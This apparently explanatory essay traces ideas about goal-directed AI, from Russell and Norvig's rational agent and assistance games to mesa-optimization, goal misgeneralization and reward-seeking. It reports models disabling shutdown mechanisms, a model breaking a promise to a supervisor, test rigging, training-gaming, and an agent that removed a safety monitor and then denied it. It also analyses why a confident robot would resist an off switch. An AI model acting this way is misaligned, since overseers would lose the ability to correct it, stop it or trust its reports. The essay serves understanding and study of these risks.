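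In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues measured how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random. Suppose a robot comes to ten junctions, each with two exits, and always takes the exit toward its charger. Someone who assumes it is heading for the charger can predict every turn, whereas random choice would produce the same sequence only once in 1,024 tries. If the robot took that exit only half the time, assuming the goal would not improve the prediction.

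These measures still depend on which goals someone judges worth considering. If the candidates include Shah's utility functions, which are tailored to fit the behaviour, the twitching robot gets a high score again. The measures therefore can't settle on their own whether a system is goal-directed, but they can show whether its behaviour fits a goal that people are worried about.

### Shutdown tests on language models

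In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. They tested the abilities separately on small tasks, then checked whether each model did as well on a combined task as those abilities should allow. Most models did worse, and their shortfalls were fairly consistent across tasks. Encouraging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. Those models are now old, and newer ones may use their abilities more fully.

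Other experiments test for the behaviour that Omohundro predicted. In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on working, even when they were instructed not to interfere with it. In a similar test, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped doing this once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

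Self-protection is one explanation for these results. Another is that the models had conflicting instructions and gave too much weight to completing the task. The second explanation partly overlaps with Omohundro's argument, in which the robot resists shutdown only because it has games left to win. In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still described it as an open question whether the most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as a cost. Kenton and colleagues' definition suggests one way to investigate. If researchers changed the test so that shutting down helped to finish the problems, a model that had resisted for the sake of the task should stop resisting, while a model with a fixed habit of disabling shutdown scripts should continue.

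## The score a system is judged by and the goal it pursues

A language model that disables a shutdown script may have a goal of finishing its task, or only a habit of removing obstacles. Russell and Norvig's definition of a rational agent applies either way, because the standard of success is outside the agent. Engineers can read the code of a hand-written program to see whether it also contains that standard. But if a system learns from its scores, nobody can easily tell what it has learned to pursue, even though the standard shaped it.

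### A program that finds square roots

The 1995 textbook lists a goal for each of its example agents. For an English tutoring program, the goal is to maximize the student's test score, although the program only prints exercises, suggestions and corrections. In a footnote, Russell and Norvig explain that such goals "do not necessarily have to be represented within the agent". The goals describe how people will judge the design.

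For the same reason, the book's outline of an agent program has no place for the performance measure. Russell and Norvig pointed to a calculator's square-root function as a program that does well without explicitly representing its measure. Given a number x, the function is judged by whether it displays a positive number whose square is x, accurate to about 15 decimal places. It starts with a guess, z = 1, and repeatedly replaces z with z − (z<sup>2</sup> − x)/(2z). If x is 2, the guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.416667 and 1.414216, and the last is within 0.000003 of the right answer.

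The program stops when z<sup>2</sup> is within 10<sup>−15</sup> of x. This weakens the example, because an outside judge would apply almost the same test. But the program does not need this test. A version that always made five corrections would find the square root of 2 to 15 places without checking anything.

Russell and Subramanian kept the utility function separate from both the agent and the environment, so the same agent in the same environment can face different tasks. They treated a deadline as part of the utility function because it determines what a late answer is worth. They wrote that an agent may contain an explicit copy of the function, but "this is by no means required".

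The machine with three decision rules uses a ranking of those rules to choose among their recommendations at the deadline. Its designer worked out the ranking from the utility function, and the machine stores only the ranking, not the function itself.

### What a score leaves behind

Training also builds the effects of a score into a system, but without a designer choosing those effects. In a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the training code has a model attempt a problem several times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score is a number in the training code that the model need not receive as an input, and after training there may be no score at all.

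The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how much one batch of training strengthens a behaviour:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

Here Δθ is the gain in the behaviour's weight, κη is a constant that depends on the training method, π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and Ā is their average advantage, meaning how far they score above the other attempts at the same problem. Suppose one behaviour appears in 40% of attempts with an advantage of 0.5, and another appears in 2% with an advantage of 1. The first gains 0.2κη and the second gains 0.02κη, so the common behaviour gains ten times as much even though the rare one scores better.

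The formula leaves out why the model behaved as it did. If one model writes correct code to help the user and another writes the same code to please whatever is scoring it, training strengthens both equally.

### Objectives that training might produce

*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described how a system could acquire an internal objective that differs from its training score. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by an objective represented inside it. Training is such a search, since it looks for settings of a model that earn a high score, and it may produce a model that is itself an optimizer. The paper calls that model's objective a mesa-objective.

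By this definition, a taxi that searches for a route to a stored destination is an optimizer, but one that only brakes whenever the car in front brakes is not. Training could produce either kind of program. Hubinger and colleagues thought an optimizer was more likely when the task was varied enough that a program could store less knowledge by searching for answers than by remembering a response to every situation.

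One of their examples is a cleaning robot. Its designers score it on how little dust remains in a room, but it learns the goal of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner. In the training rooms, pursuing that goal also earns a good score. In a room with a potted plant, the robot may vacuum up the soil.

Russell and Norvig had warned in 1995 about a different failure, in which an agent does well on a bad measure. If people measure a cleaner by the amount of dirt it cleans up, they wrote, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up quickly. Its designers should change the measure. The robot with the potted plant already has a reasonable measure but does badly on it, so its designers should change the training rooms instead.

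Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about a model that knows it is in training. If its objective extends beyond training, and it expects training to change that objective unless it scores well, it has a reason to score well until training ends. It would be protecting its objective, much as the chess robot in Omohundro's argument protects its utility function. Its good behaviour during training would then be poor evidence of what it will do afterwards.

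Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer is precise, but it may leave out systems that matter. A system could steer reliably toward some outcome through many learned habits, without storing an objective or searching for ways to meet it. Such a system would not count as an optimizer, but it could still be hard to stop.

### An agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration came in 2022, when Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Agents earned a reward for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

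In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. In one experiment, researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward, so the agents had no reason to learn one instead of the other. When the researchers then put the coin elsewhere, agents sometimes missed it, but they missed it less often if the coin had also been moved in some of the training levels.

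The experiment is good evidence that these agents were not pursuing the coin wherever it was. It is weaker evidence that they had a goal of reaching the end, because reflexes for running right and jumping over things would produce much the same behaviour. One could tell the two apart by building levels in which the end is on the left, or in which an agent has to go back before it can go forward, because an agent with only the reflexes would keep running right.

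### "Reward is not the optimization target"

Alex Turner, who had earlier proved theorems about optimal policies and shutdown, argued in the 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained system will not usually have reward itself as its goal. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats an example credited to the essay, about a system that picks up trash. Training might give the system a rule that is roughly "if the trash detector is active near the centre of the image, grab". The system acquired this rule because grabbing trash earned a reward, but the rule does not refer to reward.

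Turner also considered a system that can plan. Suppose the trash collector learns that pressing a certain button would give it an enormous reward. If it has never pressed the button, training has not reinforced pressing it. If its goal is to collect trash, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because the reward might change its goal to pressing buttons. AIXI, by contrast, would press the button because it calculates expected reward directly.

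An obvious reply is that reinforcement learning is designed to produce systems that get a high reward, so describing them as maximizing reward is accurate. This is reasonable as a description of how well-trained systems behave in situations like those in training. But Turner's claim was about what such systems would do elsewhere, and the CoinRun agents show why that can be different. (The reward hypothesis, which concerns the goals a reward can express, is compatible with either view.)

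A better objection is that some systems have learned about reward. The trash collector has no concept of a score, but a language model is trained on a lot of text about tests and grading. If reasoning about the grader, the process that scores its answers, leads to better scores, training will strengthen that reasoning just as it strengthens the trash collector's tendency to grab trash. Turner's own mechanism can therefore produce a system that pursues reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that anyone who finds this plausible should also expect systems that pursue something close to reward, and that these would carry different risks from systems that pursue reward itself.

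Researchers call a system reward-seeking if it works out what its grader rewards and acts on that. Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of systems that do both, only one, or neither.

| Behaviour | Reward hacking? | Reward-seeking? |
|---|---|---|
| A boat in a racing game spins in circles because this scores points | Yes | No |
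| A model considers rigging its tests, but expects a grader to notice and refrains | No | Yes |
| A model rigs its tests because it expects a higher score | Yes | Yes |
| A model solves the problem without thinking about scores | No | No |

The model that refrains from rigging its tests behaves exactly as its designers want, so ordinary testing would not reveal a problem.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

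In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published a way to tell such models apart. They changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether the model's behaviour changed too (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

To test whether a model sides with its grader over users, Højmark and colleagues trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, that described what graders and users prefer. Telling the model directly what its grader wants does not work well, because the model may suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. In one set of documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. A second copy of the same model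 got documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy uses the style that the grader prefers in its documents, the model is siding with the grader over users.

The experiment needs both opposing preferences. In an earlier version, the documents described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. To check the improved method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

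Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
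|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both cases, and the gap between them grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The gap is more informative than the individual percentages, because the documents seem to have made both versions think more about honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, describes a similar pattern in a test where the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

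On questions of coding style, the model also became more likely to side with the grader during training, while its preferences between the other parties changed little. So it is unlikely that the model was simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

The study goes further than CoinRun because it changes the suspected target while keeping the task the same. It shows that the late version's beliefs about the grader affected what it did, but not why they did. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other goal, and Højmark and colleagues' definition deliberately covers both. The model might also have learned a habit of doing whatever graders reward, without searching for ways to get a higher score. The saved versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results may not apply to models that companies release.

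Evidence from inside a model could help distinguish these possibilities. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents how easily it could exploit its environment for reward. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to counteract its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation therefore affected what the model did, but the model might still have used it to pursue a goal other than reward, just as a student can study what will be on an exam because they want to be a doctor.

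The o3 result may also depend on the model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and differences in the model and training process could explain the result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking.

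### Why some traits spread in training

Training can also spread traits that nobody rewards. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that biologists use for natural selection. For a trait that one can identify from a model's answers, it is:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly an answer shows it, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers that show the trait tend to become more likely.

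Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and a user has suggested an answer to each one. The model agrees with the user in 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so it agrees half the time overall. If a training step that rewards only correctness makes every correct answer 20% more likely and every wrong answer 20% less likely, agreement rises to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%.

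Soubki and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a small language model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint, and earned a reward only for correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Like the CoinRun agents, it had learned to rely on a cue that often accompanied reward.

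The equation closely matched the measured changes, but it is true by definition, so the match mainly shows that the researchers estimated its terms well. They also needed the model from after the training step to calculate ω, so the equation can explain which answers caused a trait to spread but cannot by itself predict the change before training. The Beam report attempted such predictions, using how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favoured it.

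In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues gave a more detailed account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several training processes. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified model, in which reward-seeking can start very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough.

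Suppose training lasts for 1,000 rounds, split equally between two environments. A habit that works in only one of them can gain strength in at most 500 rounds. With 100 environments, the limit falls to 10 rounds, while a strategy that works in every environment can still gain strength in all 1,000.

These accounts measure how common a trait is, so they can include reward-seeking only if researchers have some other way to detect it. The argument about variety also applies to working out what the user wants, a strategy that can be used everywhere and earns just as much reward when the grader rewards what users want. Which of the two strategies spreads faster depends on how common each is at the start and how often the grader rewards something other than what users want.

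## Russell's revision of the standard model

In the 1995 textbook, Russell and Norvig warned only in a footnote about a vacuum cleaner that brings in dirt to clean. They took the example as a reminder that "you often get what you ask for". People want a clean floor, they wrote, but cleanliness is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt. They proposed choosing a better measure, then defined a rational agent as one that maximizes whatever measure it has.

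Stuart Russell later concluded that better measures would not be enough. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, he argued that AI researchers should stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective. The textbook's fourth edition, published the following year, took the same position.

### An objective nobody can write down

Russell and Norvig use the term "standard model" for the usual approach, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimizes it. Other fields work the same way. Control engineers minimize a cost, for example, and statisticians minimize a loss. In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig call the standard model a useful guide but "probably not the right model in the long run", because it "assumes that we will supply a fully specified objective to the machine".

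Unlike chess, driving has no built-in objective. Telling a taxi to reach its destination safely is not enough, because every trip carries some risk of injury, and a taxi that put safety strictly first would never leave the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk to accept for a faster trip, how much the taxi may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake. In 1995, Russell and Norvig left such trade-offs to whoever writes the performance measure. By the fourth edition, they doubted that anyone could settle them all in advance.

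Researchers in a laboratory can reset a system, correct its objective and try again. They can't do this once a system has acted in the real world, and Russell and Norvig expect the consequences of a wrong objective to get worse as systems become more intelligent. Even a chess machine, if it could act beyond the board, might blackmail its opponent or bribe the audience to rustle while the opponent was thinking. Russell and Norvig compare this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and whose food and family then turned to gold too.

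Russell's main example from existing technology is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Software whose objective is to get clicks can learn to make people's tastes more predictable instead of learning what they like. Russell suggested that this may be contributing to polarization.

Russell's argument that objectives are incomplete is convincing, but an incomplete objective is not always dangerous. An ordinary vacuum cleaner scored on the dirt it collects does no harm, even though that score leaves out nearly everything people care about. The omissions matter when a machine can affect the things left out and would score higher by doing so. More capable machines are more likely to meet both conditions.

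### Three principles

In Russell's view, the field went wrong by borrowing its definition of intelligence from people. It makes sense to call people intelligent when they achieve their own objectives, because they are entitled to have some. Machines have no such entitlement, so Russell wanted them to pursue ours. *Human Compatible* proposes three principles for designing them:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
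2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that machines would be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions. Russell found it puzzling that they had not also made machines uncertain about the objective. A program that recommends medical treatment, for instance, starts without information about how a patient weighs a longer life against a more comfortable one.

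Russell and Norvig announced the change in the fourth edition's preface. They write that a system may now be unsure what the people it works for want, and has to find out what to maximize. The rest of the book changed less. The section on unknown preferences takes up about four pages, and they admit that almost all the technical material still belongs to the standard model, because almost all the research does.

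### Assistance games

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell had turned the idea into mathematics in 2016, under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same payoff, which depends on the person's preferences, written θ. The person knows θ. The robot has only a probability for each possible θ, which it revises as it watches what the person does. Together they try to maximize:

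E[Σ γ<sup>t</sup> r(s<sub>t</sub>, h<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>; θ)]

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the state of the world at step t, h<sub>t</sub> and a<sub>t</sub> are the person's and the robot's actions, r is the payoff for that step, and γ is a discount on later payoffs.

Suppose an automated taxi assigns a probability of 0.5 to its passenger being in a hurry. Passengers in a hurry have an 80% chance of asking how long the trip will take, and other passengers have a 20% chance. If the passenger asks, the probability that they are in a hurry rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

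A passenger who knows that the taxi reasons like this might ask the question to hurry it along. If everyone in a hurry did so and nobody else asked, the question would show for certain that the passenger was in a hurry. What the robot should infer from an action therefore depends on the person's whole strategy, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this a distinctive feature of assistance games. The person's best strategy also depends on what the robot currently believes. In one of the paper's examples, the person wants an upright structure and does not care where it stands or which way it faces, so a robot that watched the person build one could easily conclude that they preferred the position they happened to choose.

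Uncertainty about the passenger's preferences changes the taxi's behavior only if the taxi can learn more about them. The possibility of further evidence gives it reasons to watch, ask questions and avoid drastic steps in the meantime. Without it, the taxi could average the payoffs over the possible preferences and would act exactly like a machine with one fixed objective.

### The off-switch game

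Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple assistance game to study whether a robot would let people turn it off. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
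|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | | 0 |
| Waits for a person who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |
| Waits for a person who errs at rate e | 0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e | 6 − 10e |

A person who always judges correctly stops the robot only when the action is harmful, so waiting removes the losses and keeps the gains. The robot has the same kind of reason to wait as a taxi has to check a traffic report, and it should wait as long as the delay lowers the value by less than 4. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a robot can have a reason to preserve the switch if it treats a shutdown decision as evidence about human preferences. Omohundro's chess robot had no such reason, because its owner's wish to unplug it was not evidence about how to win at chess.

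Russell and Norvig state that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. A small qualification is that the machine must be unsure whether its action is good or bad. If the action were worth either 5 or 10, a sensible person would approve it in both cases, and the machine would gain nothing by waiting for approval.

People also make mistakes. If the person errs 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 5. At 40%, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above 40% the robot does better by ignoring the person.

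### What happens when the machine is confident?

The robot also has less reason to wait as it learns. Let p be the probability that the action is good, with p at least one half, and let e be the probability that the person errs. Acting at once is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, so waiting is better only when 1 − p is greater than e, meaning that the robot considers itself more likely to be wrong than the person. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan and thinks the person errs 5% of the time expects 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from waiting. It will act without waiting, and if the person tries to switch it off, it has a reason to resist.

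Russell answers in part that this is harmless if the machine is right. If someone could specify an objective completely and correctly, the standard model would apply as a special case of the new one, and deferring to people would only let human errors do damage. He also says the machine should start with suitably broad beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot playing an assistance game does not leave people worse off, assuming its initial beliefs do not rule out their true preferences.

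That assumption is hard to guarantee. A taxi might, for example, be built to assume that passengers care only about speed and price. A passenger who gets carsick always picks the smoothest road, which is also the cheapest, so with every trip the taxi becomes more certain that the passenger wants to save money. When roadworks make the cheap road bumpy, the taxi takes it without asking. People most need an off switch when a machine is confident and wrong, which is when the theorem doesn't protect them.

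### Reading preferences from behaviour

A robot that learns people's preferences from their behaviour has to allow for their mistakes. A chess player whose mistake leads to checkmate, for example, did not want to lose. Russell and Norvig accept that allowing for mistakes is difficult, because people's choices depend on their preferences through "a very complex cognitive architecture that is hard to invert".

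A robot with a wrong model of human error may act when it should wait, or wait when it should act. Suppose, in the off-switch game, that the person never errs but the robot believes they err 45% of the time. The robot estimates the value of waiting at 1.5, so it acts at once for an expected value of 2, when waiting would have yielded 6. If the person really errs half the time and the robot believes they never do, it waits and gets an expected value of 1 instead of 2. With these numbers, underestimating people does more harm than overestimating them, and it also leads the robot to override them.

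Russell replies by including human imperfection in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did so for people who choose imperfectly, and a 2019 paper by Lawrence Chan and others studied people who are still finding out what they like. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the person as sending a message, such as a set of choices, to a robot that has to work out both what the person prefers and how rational they are. But the paper assumes that both players know the possible types of person in advance, and a designer would have to supply that knowledge.

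Better models can reduce this problem but not remove it. A passenger who picks a slow road may like the view or may have misjudged the traffic, and the choice alone does not show which. Dietterich's example of Garfield emptying the refrigerator had the same difficulty. Asking the passenger would help, but people can also be mistaken about their own reasons.

### Whose preferences, and when?

The basic assistance game has only one person in it. Later versions include several, but they need a rule for combining people's preferences, which can conflict. For example, if two passengers share a taxi and opening the window is worth +10 to one and −10 to the other, each would give the taxi a different instruction. Russell lists how to combine preferences among the open problems, together with how to compare the strength of different people's preferences and what to do about people who want others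 to suffer.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more fundamental objection that if someone's values are truly incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought some values were, there is no utility function for the robot to discover. A robot that is uncertain which utility function a person has still takes for granted that they have one. Russell and Norvig concede that people may lack consistent preferences, individually or as a group, so that "it may not be clear what AI systems should be doing for us". A robot could ask someone who cannot rank two outcomes to choose between them, but it should not treat the answer as a ranking the person already had.

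Preferences also change, and a machine could make its job easier by changing them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds, with preferences that can differ from one round to the next. The sequence of preferences is fixed before the first round. This makes the learning problem manageable, but it also means that the assistant cannot alter what the person wants, so the model does not cover the social media software that Russell worried about.

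### Is it still a rational agent?

The robot in an assistance game still satisfies the 1995 definition of a rational agent, although Russell's revision sounds like a break with it. The robot uses what it has perceived and what it knows to choose the action with the highest expected score. That score now depends on a fact about someone else's mind, which the robot treats like any other hidden feature of the world, such as a traffic jam round the corner. The 1995 definition also never required a machine to contain its performance measure, and the fourth edition kept that definition almost unchanged.

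Russell therefore kept the rational agent but rejected the standard model, which assumes that people can give a machine a finished objective. However, the first of his three principles is itself a fixed objective, and *The Specification Trap* similarly criticizes a system built on these principles for still optimizing against a fixed model of human preferences.

Designers of an assistance game must still specify which preferences the robot considers possible, how it models people's behavior, and whose preferences count. A mistake in any of these can do as much damage as a mistake in an objective. But a robot that considers a broad enough range of possibilities can correct some of its designers' mistakes by watching people, whereas a machine with a fixed objective has no reason to.

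### Instructions as evidence

Companies that sell language models have reached a partly similar position without using the mathematics. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the others. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but not the only one. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what someone wants.

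This is close to Russell's third principle, with instructions as one kind of behaviour the machine learns from. The Model Spec also says a model should check with people when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection. A machine uncertain about human preferences would have reason to do the same.

The two approaches differ most when the machine is confident. A robot in an assistance game acts on its estimate of what a person wants once the estimate is good enough. The Model Spec forbids this in many cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model asked to send an angry email can point out that the user may regret it, but should not treat that prediction as the user's decision. The Spec also tells models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and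 does not make this depend on how confident they are. It therefore avoids the objection about confident machines by adding a rule, whereas Russell had hoped the behaviour would follow from the machine's uncertainty.

The Spec handles disagreement by rank. OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within what developers allow. This is much easier to apply than a method for adding up everyone's preferences, but it gives no comparable standing to people outside the chain, such as the recipient of the email. They have to rely on the Spec's other values, which include minimizing harm and acting with care. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do when the values really conflict.

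Writing down how a model should behave is also easier than making it behave that way. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. It also notes that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. OpenAI is testing new ways to teach the values. If it teaches them by scoring answers, training will still optimize a measure that people wrote down, and a model could learn to satisfy the grader instead of the user.

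## Critics who reject autonomy as the aim of AI

Russell wanted to change what machines optimize, but he still expected them to choose and carry out actions themselves. Other critics objected to that expectation and wanted researchers to build tools that people control or networks that connect people. Giving an autonomous machine a better objective would not make it either of these.

### An ultrasound and a sharper machine

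Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, began the 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* by describing a prenatal scan of his child. A geneticist saw white spots around the heart, a marker for Down syndrome, and put the risk at 1 in 20. Amniocentesis would give a definite answer but had about a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

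Jordan looked up the source of the risk figure. Researchers in Britain had established the link about ten years earlier, using a lower-resolution machine. He concluded that the newer machine was probably showing noise as white spots. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why diagnoses had risen when the machine arrived. The parents declined the amniocentesis and had a healthy daughter. Jordan estimated that thousands of other people had received the same finding that day, and that some babies had died needlessly.

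Some made-up numbers show how much the resolution could matter. Suppose 25 fetuses in 10,000 have Down syndrome, and the old machine shows spots in 10 of them and in 190 of the others. The risk for a fetus with spots is then 1 in 20. If the new machine adds false spots to 20% of the scans that would have been clear, it shows spots in 13 affected fetuses and 2,147 unaffected ones, and the risk for a fetus with spots falls to about 1 in 166.

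A rational agent that believed the old figure would have made the same mistake as the geneticist, because Russell and Norvig's definition takes an agent's built-in knowledge as given. Jordan was concerned with provenance, meaning where data came from and whether conclusions drawn from it still apply. A trained person could work this out for one patient, but Jordan wanted a medical system that could do it for everyone without a person checking every decision.

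Jordan's essay distinguishes "human-imitative AI" from intelligence augmentation and intelligent infrastructure. Intelligence augmentation uses computing to extend what people can do, as a search engine extends memory and a translation program extends communication. Intelligent infrastructure is a network of computers, data and physical things that makes people's surroundings safer and more useful. Jordan expected a transport system with self-driving cars to look more like air-traffic control than like today's separate, inattentive drivers.

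Some researchers replied that a machine with human abilities could design the infrastructure for us. Jordan answered that chemical engineers did not begin by building an artificial chemist and asking it to design a factory. This comparison is less convincing now, because training on human text has produced general systems that write software and prove theorems. But such a system would still need someone to record which ultrasound machine produced the old data.

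### Control and automation as separate dimensions

Engineers have often described automation with a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. On this scale, more automation means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) proposed treating human control and automation as two independent dimensions, so a design can have high levels of both.

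A car's airbag has high automation and low human control, because no one has time to approve its release. A phone camera is high on both. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for a shaking hand, but the user previews the picture, decides when to take it, and can touch the screen to change the focus. Clocks, which Russell and Norvig count as agents, are low on both.

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, also described four ways to give a hospital patient pain relief.

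| Human control | Automation | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A drip delivers a fixed dose |
| Low | High | A machine chooses doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors |
| High | Low | The patient squeezes a trigger, and a lockout prevents frequent doses |
| High | High | The patient squeezes a trigger, and a machine chooses a safe dose for that patient |

The last design has an advantage over the fully automatic one because the trigger gives the machine information about the patient's pain that it cannot get from sensors. This advantage does not depend on a general preference for control. Russell's assistance games also rely on people providing information that the machine cannot otherwise get.

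In this framework, people can have too much control as well as too little. Shneiderman approved of ignition locks that stop drunk people from driving. His example of too much automation was the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers left an automatic flight-control system out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it. The review *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls the two kinds of failure over-control and over-automation.

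It is less clear what counts as control. Shneiderman used lifts as an example of high control with high automation, although a passenger does little more than choose a floor. A passenger in a driverless taxi also chooses where to go, yet he placed the self-driving cars of 2020 among designs with inadequate human control. The reason may be that lifts are much safer, but that is a difference in reliability rather than control. He acknowledged that researchers still needed objective measures of control and autonomy. Until such measures exist, the framework is more useful for comparing designs of one device than for ranking different devices.

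### Who keeps their bargaining power?

Critics can also object to a machine because it does what people already do. The economist Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that workers whose skills a machine can replace lose political influence as well as wages. If a machine makes them more productive, as a bulldozer does for someone who used to dig with a shovel, employers still need them and they can insist on a share of the gains. A fully automated economy could redistribute its wealth, but the trap is that everyone else would depend on the people who controlled the machines, and those without power would have no way to improve their position.

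Brynjolfsson imagined that the legendary inventor Daedalus had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but nothing like modern health or living standards, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. This conclusion holds only if the machines could not also invent, since machines that can invent may create new goods as well as make existing ones more cheaply. The argument about bargaining power still holds if machines can invent, and is stronger in that case.

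Whether a program replaces or augments people also depends on which people one considers. Jordan listed translation programs as augmentation. They do augment a traveller, but a professional translator may lose work to them. A program can replace someone even if it is not autonomous and acts only when instructed.

Brynjolfsson wanted to remove incentives that favour replacing workers, rather than slow technology down. One example was the American tax code, which in 2021 had top federal rates of 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

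### "How AI Fails Us"

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, including Jordan, combined these complaints into an attack on the aims of the leading AI companies. They argued that the companies were committed to competing with humans and to making machines autonomous, and that these commitments led to centralization. If a machine's success is measured by what it does alone, its builders have a reason to put more resources into it and involve fewer people.

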